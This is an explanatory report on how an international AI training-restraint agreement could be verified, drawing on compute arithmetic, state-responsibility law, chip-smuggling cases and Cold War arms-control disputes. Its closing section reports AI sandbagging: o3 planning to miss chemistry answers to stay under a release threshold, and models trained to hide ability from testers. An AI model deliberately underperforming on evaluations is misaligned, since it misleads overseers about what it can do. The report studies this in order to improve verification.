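Inspectors can work out from a model's weights how many operations it needs for each token, but usually not how many tokens it was trained on. For Kimi K2, Moonshot published both numbers. With 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with three times the active weights and twice the tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5,300 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization. China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could do a run of that size without a hidden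 cluster. If the agreement capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could still use the same arithmetic to show a breach, as long as they could establish that the token count was anywhere near 31 trillion.

A model's weights are excellent evidence of copying. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 open models in pairs and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. A developer that suspected theft could run such a test privately on a rival's published model, without revealing its own weights. To convince anyone else, it would need a neutral party that both sides trusted with the comparison. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a statistical resemblance between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied having built on Alibaba's model, and outsiders argued about whether the statistic meant anything. A test for copied weights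 would normally miss distillation, because a distilled model learns from another model's outputs and has its own weights.

### When several explanations are true

These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model performs as if its developer had used 20 times the permitted computation. Better algorithms might account for a factor of 4, distillation for 2.5 and hidden chips for 2 (4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20). If analysts know only that the factor for algorithms is between 3 and 8, and distillation still accounts for 2.5, the factor for hidden chips could be anywhere from 2.7 down to 1, which would mean there was no breach.

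Evidence for one explanation weakens the case for the others, because it leaves less of the gain unexplained. Suppose 60 percent of governments that train in secret would show a gain this large, compared with 20 percent of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and seeing the gain raises a trusting government's suspicion from 5 percent to 14 percent. Now suppose that government confirms from account logs that the rival's companies distilled on a large scale, and that half of honest countries whose companies did so would show such a gain. If the figure for governments that train in secret stays at 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the suspicion to 6 percent. Proof of distillation therefore removes most of the added suspicion but doesn't rule out secret training.

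The explanations may also be connected. CNAS argues that distillation saves a developer's scarce computing power, which would make it most attractive to companies with few chips. Anthropic argues that distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. If Anthropic is right, proof of a large distillation campaign should make analysts look harder for undeclared chips. Kratsios accused Moonshot of both distillation and access to restricted chips. Both claims could be true, but officials would have to prove each one separately.

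An agreement could avoid much of this guesswork by tying each released model to a declared run. Inspectors would keep a digital fingerprint of the weights from every approved run and compare it with the model the developer later released. A match would show that the model came from a run of known size, and inspectors could then use the developer's data records to check whether another model had supplied some of its ability. The developer would have to explain any model without a matching run, regardless of how well it performed. If customers can reach a model only through a company's servers, inspectors would have to check the weights there and get some assurance that the servers weren't passing questions to another model.

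## Attributing a breach to a state when others carried it out

Suppose inspectors have traced a released model to an illegal training run and proved that a private company carried it out. Only states are parties to the AI restraint agreement, so to accuse the company's government of cheating, a rival also needs attribution, the legal and factual finding that a state is responsible for an act. Under the ordinary rules of international law, a government usually isn't responsible for what private companies do, but it may be responsible for letting them do it.

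### When an act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) is the standard statement of these rules. The Commission is a group of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify and develop international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply them as customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. According to a later United Nations edition of the articles, an accuser need not show intent to harm unless the obligation itself requires it.

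| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any state organ, central or local | An army laboratory trains a forbidden model |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to exercise public authority, when it uses that authority | A private firm that licenses data centers for the government approves an illegal run |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A ministry orders a startup to do a forbidden run |
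| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | A president takes over a company's illegal training project and continues it |

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the official acts of town officials as well as ministers (Article 4), even when they exceed their powers or disobey orders (Article 7). Companies can more easily blame their staff. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's chief executive said the people facing charges of smuggling its servers had deceived the company too. A government could not escape responsibility by saying it had been deceived by officials who acted in their official capacity.

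An act can't be attributed to a state merely because one of its nationals or a company incorporated there carried it out. The Commission rejected such links because people often act on their own account. State ownership usually isn't enough either, because international law treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public authority or the government uses its ownership to bring about a particular result.

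The best-known case of adoption is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found no proof that the students who stormed the embassy were acting for Iran. But after the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and ordered it to continue, and the court treated it as Iran's own act from that point. Praise alone would probably not have been enough. A minister does not adopt a breach by congratulating a company on its new model before anyone knows that it broke the cap.

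### How much control is enough

The hardest arguments concern Article 8, because governments can support a group heavily without giving it orders. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that even this much support did not make the abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming the rebels.

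The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in its *Tadić* appeal judgment of 1999. It held that a state is responsible for the acts of an organized armed group if it has "overall control", meaning that it funds or equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activity. The accuser doesn't have to show that the state ordered each act. In the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment of 2007, the ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility because it stretched the required connection between a state and the group's conduct too far. The court applied the stricter test of effective control and found no proof that Serbia had directed the massacre at Srebrenica.

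Suppose a government pays most of an AI company's costs, supplies its chips and helps set its research plan. If the company does a forbidden run, the run might count as the government's act under the overall control test. Under the effective control test, the accuser would need evidence about that particular run, such as a ministry's order to start it. The effective control test, which the ICJ uses, would be more likely to apply in a dispute between states. The overall control test, from *Tadić*, also suits companies badly because the tribunal designed it for groups with a military hierarchy and required more specific proof for individuals and loosely organized groups.

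There may be an easier way to satisfy Article 8. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, writing about cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. If he is right, proving that the state instructed the company to do the run would be enough, even if the company was otherwise independent. Investigators would then do better to look for that instruction than to document years of subsidies.

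### The duty to prevent private breaches

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. The International Law Commission gives the example of a crowd that seizes an embassy. The host state isn't responsible for the crowd's acts as such, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. The usual standard is due diligence, which means making reasonable efforts given what the state knew and could do.

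A state can breach a duty of due diligence even when the act it failed to prevent cannot be attributed to it. Although the ICJ did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

Outsiders have difficulty proving what a state knew, and the ICJ made some allowance for this in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and nobody established who had laid them. The court held that control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines. But it allowed the victim to rely more freely on indirect evidence, because Albania's control made direct evidence hard to get. Albania had been watching the channel closely, so the court concluded that it must have known about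 the mines and was responsible for failing to warn ships.

The same reasoning would work better for large AI sites than for small ones. A government could hardly overlook a secret 40-megawatt data center for long, since somebody has to connect it to the grid, but it could easily miss 16 chips in a rented room.

How much a state must do depends on the wording of the treaty, and the draft by Scher and colleagues varies its wording from one obligation to another:

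| Subject | What each party promises | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters above the size limit | It "ensures" that they are in declared facilities | A hidden cluster is a breach, whatever the government knew |
| Training above the caps | It will "not permit" anyone in its jurisdiction to do it | Arguably a breach only if officials knew or neglected their duties |
| Development of superintelligence | It "prohibits and prevents" it | Arguably a breach whenever prevention fails |
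| Chip sales that might create new clusters | It makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor them | A breach only if the efforts were inadequate |

If a private company builds a secret cluster and uses it for an illegal training run, its government could therefore be in breach of the chip rule, but it would be unclear whether the government had also broken the training rule. An accuser could also cite the draft's presumption that such runs aim at superintelligence, and argue that the government broke its stronger promise to prevent superintelligence from being developed. Negotiators could avoid this argument by choosing one standard for training and stating it plainly.

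### A laboratory whose officials look away

Suppose a private laboratory is training a model above the cap, and a provincial official finds out but does nothing because the provincial government wants the jobs. The training run itself is probably not the state's act, because the official's silence does not amount to instructing the laboratory. But the official is part of the state, so failing to act would probably breach the state's promises under the draft, at least if enforcing the limits was part of the official's job. This would be true even if the national government knew nothing.

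From outside, a government's tacit approval of a breach looks the same as ignorance of it, because in both cases the government does nothing. A rival that suspects a laboratory can tell the two apart by sending the government a formal notice with the site's address. A week of inaction afterwards might be ordinary bureaucracy, but six months would be hard to explain innocently. The notice may also reveal how the rival found the site and give the laboratory time to clean up.

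Evidence that the ministry released restricted chips for the run, or chose its size, could justify treating the run as an act of the state rather than something the state failed to prevent. A dated report from the official to the capital, followed by a quick shutdown, would support the government's claim that it had done its duty.

### Smugglers who supply a national champion

Governments often favor one company, a national champion, to lead an industry. If smugglers supply that company with undeclared chips, its government benefits, and a rival may assume the government ordered the smuggling. American and Taiwanese prosecutors have brought many chip-smuggling cases since late 2025, but the evidence in the public records rarely links the smuggling to a government. The table lists the prosecutors' allegations, some of which defendants have admitted.

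| Case | Scale | Link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two further shipments stopped | Over $3.89 million wired from China |
| Hao Global, Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Over $50 million wired from China |
| Super Micro, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary | Brokers with customers in China |
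| Keelung, Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips | Chinese customers |

In the Florida case, the four defendants used a company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a real estate deal. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Beijing's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and use it to modernize its military, but doesn't allege that any Chinese official directed the defendants.

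The Texas investigation came somewhat closer to a large Chinese company. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, one defendant ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology firm. The announcement doesn't name the firm or connect it to the government. The owner of Hao Global pleaded guilty, and CyberScoop reports that his plea agreement describes his customers as Chinese businesses.

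The Super Micro case is the largest of the four. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. It, too, mentions customers in China but no state body. One defendant, the broker Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

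Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that 74 of the 130 servers allegedly entered China.

The lack of accusations against Beijing is only weak evidence of its innocence. The crime in the American cases is exporting without a license, so prosecutors don't have to find out who in China wanted the chips. A wire transfer may show which bank the payer used but not whether a ministry supplied the money. More information may emerge, since EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

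In the Super Micro case, the reported link is to Thailand's national AI program. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who identified the intermediary as OBON, a Bangkok company that created Thailand's national cloud champion, Siam AI, and who named Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denied any involvement, and Siam AI's chief executive denied that Siam AI was involved. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Even if the whole account is true, helping to build a national AI program doesn't make a company a state organ.

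A champion's possession of smuggled chips would also be weak evidence that its government ordered the smuggling, because champions have the money and the need to buy chips for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a champion would have such chips in 90 percent of countries whose governments organized smuggling and in 60 percent of those whose governments did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so finding the chips would raise the probability that the government was responsible from 5 percent to about 7 percent. An order to customs officers to let the crates through would be far stronger evidence. If the government prosecuted the buyers and handed over the chips, that would count in its favor.

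The MIRI draft would reduce how much investigators had to prove about a state's role in a breach. It requires 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body before any transfer of AI chips, and both governments must help arrange an international shipment. An unannounced shipment would breach these rules, and investigators could ask each government what its customs service had checked without first proving that either had organized the smuggling.

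### Rented chips and researchers abroad

A company from one country may rent chips in another and do an illegal run there. In the Kimi K3 dispute, the White House alleged a similar arrangement, in which Moonshot had used restricted chips in Thailand. Under the MIRI draft, the host country is most clearly responsible, because the run takes place on its territory. It should have reported the run in advance and admitted inspectors.

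The company's home government could say the run was outside its jurisdiction. A rival could answer that a state has jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they operate. The draft's definitions don't include "jurisdiction", so they don't settle this.

Renting chips abroad is weak evidence of a plot. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that US law generally allowed it and that Chinese companies including Alibaba were doing so, although Washington has since tightened its rules. If the home government had told the company to train abroad, the breach would be attributed to the home state, because Article 8 applies wherever the work happens. The host state might then share the blame. According to the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, a state incurs responsibility if it provides aid with a view to another state's breach. A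 host that knew only that a foreign customer was renting chips would not meet that description, but messages between the two governments about the training run might show that the host meant to help with the breach.

The question of jurisdiction also arises when individual researchers act without a company. If citizens of one country move to another and do banned research there, their home state isn't responsible for it just because they are its citizens. It can usually outlaw the work, but it can't send police abroad to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world, and an AI restraint agreement could copy that rule. The home state would then be at fault if it had never passed the law or had ignored a credible report.

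Investigators should look at who pays the researchers and who receives their results. Researchers on leave from a military institute that still pays their salaries and gets weekly reports are probably working for their state. If they resigned, moved their families and publish everything, they more likely acted on their own. Many cases would fall in between, such as a professor with a state university post at home and a company job abroad.

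### What Pakistan knew about A.Q. Khan

The closest precedent for a dispute over what a government knew is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of foreign suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003, Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted and found centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory on board. Libya soon gave up its weapons program and handed over its records. By early 2004, there was little doubt that the sales had happened, but it was much less clear who in Pakistan had approved them.

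Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said that the government had not authorized the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or American investigators question him directly. In 2008, Khan withdrew the confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, which Musharraf denied. A letter that surfaced in 2011 appeared to describe North Korean payments of more than $3 million to Pakistani military officers. The officers called it a forgery. Flights between the two countries were not clear evidence either, because Pakistan was also buying missile technology from North Korea.

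Under the 2001 articles, the army's knowledge might not have mattered. Khan headed a state laboratory, so his sales were Pakistan's acts if he made them in his official capacity, even if he disobeyed orders, but not if he was trading privately for personal profit. He used the laboratory's technology and contacts, which supports treating the sales as official, but much of the manufacturing took place in private foreign workshops.

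No court ever decided whether Pakistan was responsible. Even if one had found that it was, that alone would not have proved a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan had never joined. The United States, which wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, publicly accepted that the government had not been involved. In April 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw this kind of trade by private groups and to control the materials involved. Other governments can check whether a state has met these requirements without finding out what its officials knew.

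Pakistan also controlled the most important witness. An AI restraint agreement could reduce that problem by giving inspectors the right to interview anyone a government arrests for a breach. Prisoners may repeat the official story out of fear, so inspectors would need to see them alone and compare their accounts with the records.

### Making states answer for every private breach

The International Law Commission's articles let states replace the ordinary rules with a special rule for a particular subject, and states have done so for space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to authorize and continually supervise private activities. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only governments to operate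 in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for business.

In 2018, an American startup, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission, fearing that they would be too small to track. The regulator later fined the company $900,000. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States could not have treated the satellites as a private matter, even though it had forbidden the launch.

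A similar rule for AI would remove one of the four things that an accuser has to prove. If the accuser is 80 percent sure of each, their confidence in the whole charge would rise from 41 to 51 percent. The MIRI draft's presumption about the developer's aim also removes the need to prove intent, which would raise confidence to 64 percent. Governments would also have a strong reason to supervise their companies and would gain nothing by acting through a private front.

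However, the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define "national activities", so an AI rule copied from it would leave the rented-chip case unsettled. The company, the chips and the cloud provider might be in three different countries. An AI rule should name one state as responsible for each run, and the state where the chips are seems the best choice because it can send inspectors or cut the power. The company's home state could keep a separate duty to investigate.

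Governments would have good reasons to refuse strict responsibility. Suppose that a large country has 10,000 owners of small clusters and that one owner in 5,000 breaks a cap each year (invented figures). The country can expect two private breaches a year. If these are independent, strict responsibility would put even an honest government in breach in 86 percent of years. The burden would be heaviest for countries with the most chips and private laboratories, above all the United States. The MIRI draft also contemplates other parties disabling a violator's chips if violations persist, so a government could face an attack on its data centers over crimes it had tried to prevent.

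Strict responsibility could also discourage honest reporting. If the report the draft requires after an illegal run counts as a confession, some officials will prefer to shut the run down quietly. A hostile state might also pay someone to commit a breach on a rival's territory so that the rival is held responsible.

One compromise would separate the remedy from the punishment. Any government with an illegal training run on its territory would have to stop it, surrender the weights for supervised destruction and let inspectors investigate, even if it had not known about the run. Other parties could impose sanctions only if the government had ordered the run, tolerated it or neglected listed duties such as licensing data centers and checking chip sales. A government that reported a breach promptly would be exempt from sanctions unless it had ordered the run. Inspectors could check compliance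 with most of the listed duties from ordinary records, but they would struggle to prove that a government had secretly ordered a run.

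## Disputes over a measured limit: missile range, test yield and training compute

In a dispute over a measured limit, two governments agree that a missile, nuclear test or training run exists and whose it is, but disagree about whether its range, yield or compute exceeds the limit. Washington and Moscow had two long disputes of this kind. The American accusation was probably right in one and probably wrong in the other, and outsiders had great difficulty telling which.

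### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that Washington had taken years to reach this conclusion. Either intelligence analysts had disagreed about the missile, or its early flights had stayed under 500 km.

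At first, Russia did not acknowledge the missile. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia admitted the missile existed only after the United States published its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then said the missile's range was legal, and the dispute became about how far it could fly.

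*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* sets out the American case. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either set of tests could pass as legal on its own. If the missile was the same in both, however, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia was developing similar, legal cruise missiles at the same site, so the long flights had a possible innocent explanation.

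In January 2019, Russia showed the missile's container and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. According to TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, the general in charge, Mikhail Matveyevsky, said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. He said this was 10 km less than the range of an older missile, the 9M728, because a more powerful warhead and a new control system had added weight. He also said that the factory loaded the fuel and that troops could not add more.

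The display could not settle the question, because visitors could measure the missile's container but not its range. Matveyevsky also said that, apart from strategic missiles, every surface-to-surface missile launched from the Kapustin Yar range between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the treaty limit, a claim Washington could have tested. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), an independent analysis, pointed out that this contradicted the American account unless Russia was leaving out naval missiles. It predicted that the United States would repeat its earlier position, although it could have answered by stating exactly where the claim was false.

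The United States did not publish the tracking data for the long flights or explain how it had detected them. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out the detection method. Russia therefore knew more about the evidence than the public did, and everyone else had to decide which government to believe. The United States left the treaty that August.

Better public evidence came six years later from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes fragments marked 9M729 from an attack on a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Ukrainian prosecutors later told Reuters that the missile had flown over 1,200 km. Outside experts thought the debris was probably genuine, although Reuters could not verify where and when a later set of photographs was taken.

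Russia was free to extend the missile's range after 2019, so a flight in 2025 doesn't prove what the missile could do while the treaty was in force. But Russia had described a missile with a range of 480 km and a fixed load of fuel. Flying two and a half times that far would normally require a substantially different missile, so the American account now looks much more likely.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

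The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, but its yield was hard to measure.

American analysts worked from the seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. They measured the height of the first waves, corrected for distance and calculated a magnitude. They then found the yield from a formula:

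magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

The constants a and b came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, whose yields were known. The bias correction allowed for differences in geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same explosion therefore appears 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

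Because the scale is logarithmic, that is a big difference in yield. The US government's values for a and b are classified, but if we assume b is 0.75, an uncorrected bias of 0.35 makes a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 440 kilotons. American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above it. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the center's scientific panel accepted the need for a bias correction in 1977, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Under the same assumptions as before, half the correction would still make a 150-kiloton test look like 260 kilotons. The panel had reduced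 the risk of missing a violation by accepting more false alarms. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Some critics thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow, and had thereby counted apparent 300-kiloton violations as compliance. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh 1987) argued instead that failing to account properly for geology had led to false accusations. The physical evidence favors Evernden and Marsh. The Alaskan test preceded Carter's decision by more than a decade, and measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also indicate unusually hot rock under the western United States.

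Random error was a separate problem. Officials described the American method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tests right at the limit, about half of its tests will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit.

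Some US officials treated the uncertainty as evidence of guilt. Van der Vink and Paine quote the head of the US arms control agency, who told Congress in 1988 that the government couldn't verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave that as the reason for calling violations likely. Van der Vink and Paine were critics of US policy, and their account is not independent of the congressional study, which van der Vink directed. But Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

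### The Joint Verification Experiment

Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent measurements. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for methods that are equally accurate:

combined factor = K^(1/√Z)

Here K is the uncertainty factor of each method and Z is the number of methods. Three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, give a combined factor of 1.5. Bias doesn't shrink this way, because every station that records waves from the same site shares the error. Calibration corrects the bias by measuring an explosion of known yield at that site.

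In August and September 1988, the two countries did this in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site. The Americans promoted a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast it does so indicates the yield. The US government claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

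The first result was embarrassing because CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, according to figures in the *Washington Post* that van der Vink and Paine cite. Soviet seismologists got 140, using the kind of distant measurement that Washington had called unreliable. The American negotiator said the test was clearly below 150. These statements are compatible because, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test could measure anywhere from 108 to 182.

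*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated the yield of the explosion in Kazakhstan at 118 kilotons, using data from four seismic stations within 750 km. It used a different type of wave, which travels through the crust and is less affected by the hot rock deep under Nevada. Outsiders could not check the estimate against official data because the US government refused to release the measurements.

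The experiment was valuable mainly because it gave each government information about the other's test site. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*, an American participant said that his side had never seen Soviet yields before, and that its rock samples were the first Soviet geological data it had seen. The two governments also exchanged the yields of some past tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* says that comparing methods made it possible to agree on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. That year's American compliance report no longer called violations "likely", and referred only to what past evidence had suggested.

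Soviet consent to calibrating the test site was itself evidence that the Soviet Union had not been cheating. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, calibration would improve yield estimates for old tests as well as new ones, so a government that had been cheating for a decade would have had good reason to refuse.

### A training run close to the cap

Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run in much the same way, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's rated speed and an assumed utilization.

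Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and a rival government uses satellite images and power readings to estimate a declared run. The developer gives slightly lower figures. (These figures are invented.)

| | Rival's estimate | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in use | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| Days of training | 100 | 95 |
| Utilization | 45% | 40% |
| Total | 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

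None of the differences is suspicious. A tenth of the chips might be spares or under repair, the building may have been used for tests for five days before training began, and utilization varies widely between jobs. But the errors multiply together, so the rival calculates that the run exceeded the cap, while the developer reports that it was 12 percent below.

The rival can also calculate how far off its estimate might be. Suppose that, 95 percent of the time, its chip count is within a factor of 1.2 of the truth, its time within 1.15 and its utilization within 1.3. If the three errors are independent, they combine like this:

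(ln F)² = (ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.15)² + (ln 1.3)²

This makes F, the factor for the whole estimate, about 1.42. The 95 percent range therefore runs from 8.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cap is well inside it.

Developers who want the best model they can legally build will train close to the cap, much as the nuclear powers tested close to 150 kilotons. With errors of this size, an honest run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to break the cap 39 percent of the time. To cut that false alarm rate to 1 percent, the rival would have to ignore any estimate below 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would then have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation only if the run reached about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the cap.

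Shared errors are more dangerous, as they were in Kazakhstan. If a country's chips typically achieve 35 percent utilization and its rival assumes 45 percent, the rival will overestimate the compute used in every run there by 29 percent. That one wrong assumption could produce ten apparent violations in a row, which would look like a pattern of cheating.

An AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment could correct this. Inspectors and the developer would train an agreed model with a known number of operations on the developer's own chips, time the run and calculate the utilization. If this test cut the utilization error to 5 percent, and site visits and logs cut the errors in chip count and training time to 2 percent each, the combined factor would fall from 1.42 to 1.06. The rival would then have a 95 percent chance of catching a run of 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the same 1 percent false-alarm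 rate.

One trial would not be enough for every kind of model, because utilization changes with the model's design and the number of chips. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a similar warning about nuclear tests, saying that a calibration explosion might be valid only for nearby rock of the same type. Inspectors could also check the result using the number of weights and tokens, if the developer disclosed them. Neither method would help if the parties disagreed about what counts as training.

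Negotiators of the 1974 nuclear treaty also agreed to accept one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers could not predict a bomb's exact yield. Such an allowance would be less necessary in an AI agreement, because a developer can count operations during training and stop before reaching the cap.

Better measurements would not settle how much error is tolerable. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they thought a few undetected tests above the limit would bring the Soviet Union little military benefit. The Reagan administration cited the same uncertainty as a reason not to rely on the treaty. In an earlier dispute, in 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable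 uncertainty, and expects similar arguments over a compute threshold. Negotiators could limit these arguments by agreeing in advance how large a breach the system must catch and how often it must catch one that size.

### What a capability test measures

A limit on what models can do would be closer to the limit on missile range. The INF Treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the longest distance it had flown in a test, and the range of a new type of cruise missile as the farthest it could fly, in its standard design, before its fuel ran out.

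An AI agreement could copy either rule. A limit on a model's highest recorded score would let both sides check the same number, but a developer could stay within it by not testing very hard. A limit on what the model could do with the best possible effort would address the real danger, but testers would never know whether they had reached the maximum, because a model has no clear stopping point like a missile running out of fuel.

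Giving a model more attempts at each problem can raise its score considerably. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, solved 71 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. If an agreement had set the limit at 80 percent, whether the same weights were legal would have depended on which method was used.

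Models can also underperform on purpose. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models, reported an example in September 2025. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test, along with a document saying that OpenAI would not release a model that scored above 50 percent. In some runs, o3's written reasoning included a plan to get questions wrong to keep its score below that level. The test was artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary evaluations. But the result means a government could report a low score in good faith and be wrong about the model's ability, whereas Russia presumably knew how far its missile could fly.

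In an exercise published in December 2025, researchers led by the UK's AI Security Institute studied how well testers could detect this. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. The most effective remedy was to train a model briefly on a correct solution. Even a single example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform.

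A jump in score after such training is therefore ambiguous. A rival could say that the testers had uncovered a hidden ability, and the developer could say that they had taught the model something new. Testers could reduce the doubt by giving the same training to models whose original scores both sides accept as genuine and measuring how much those scores rise. If those models typically gain 5 points and the suspect model gains 30, concealment becomes much more plausible.

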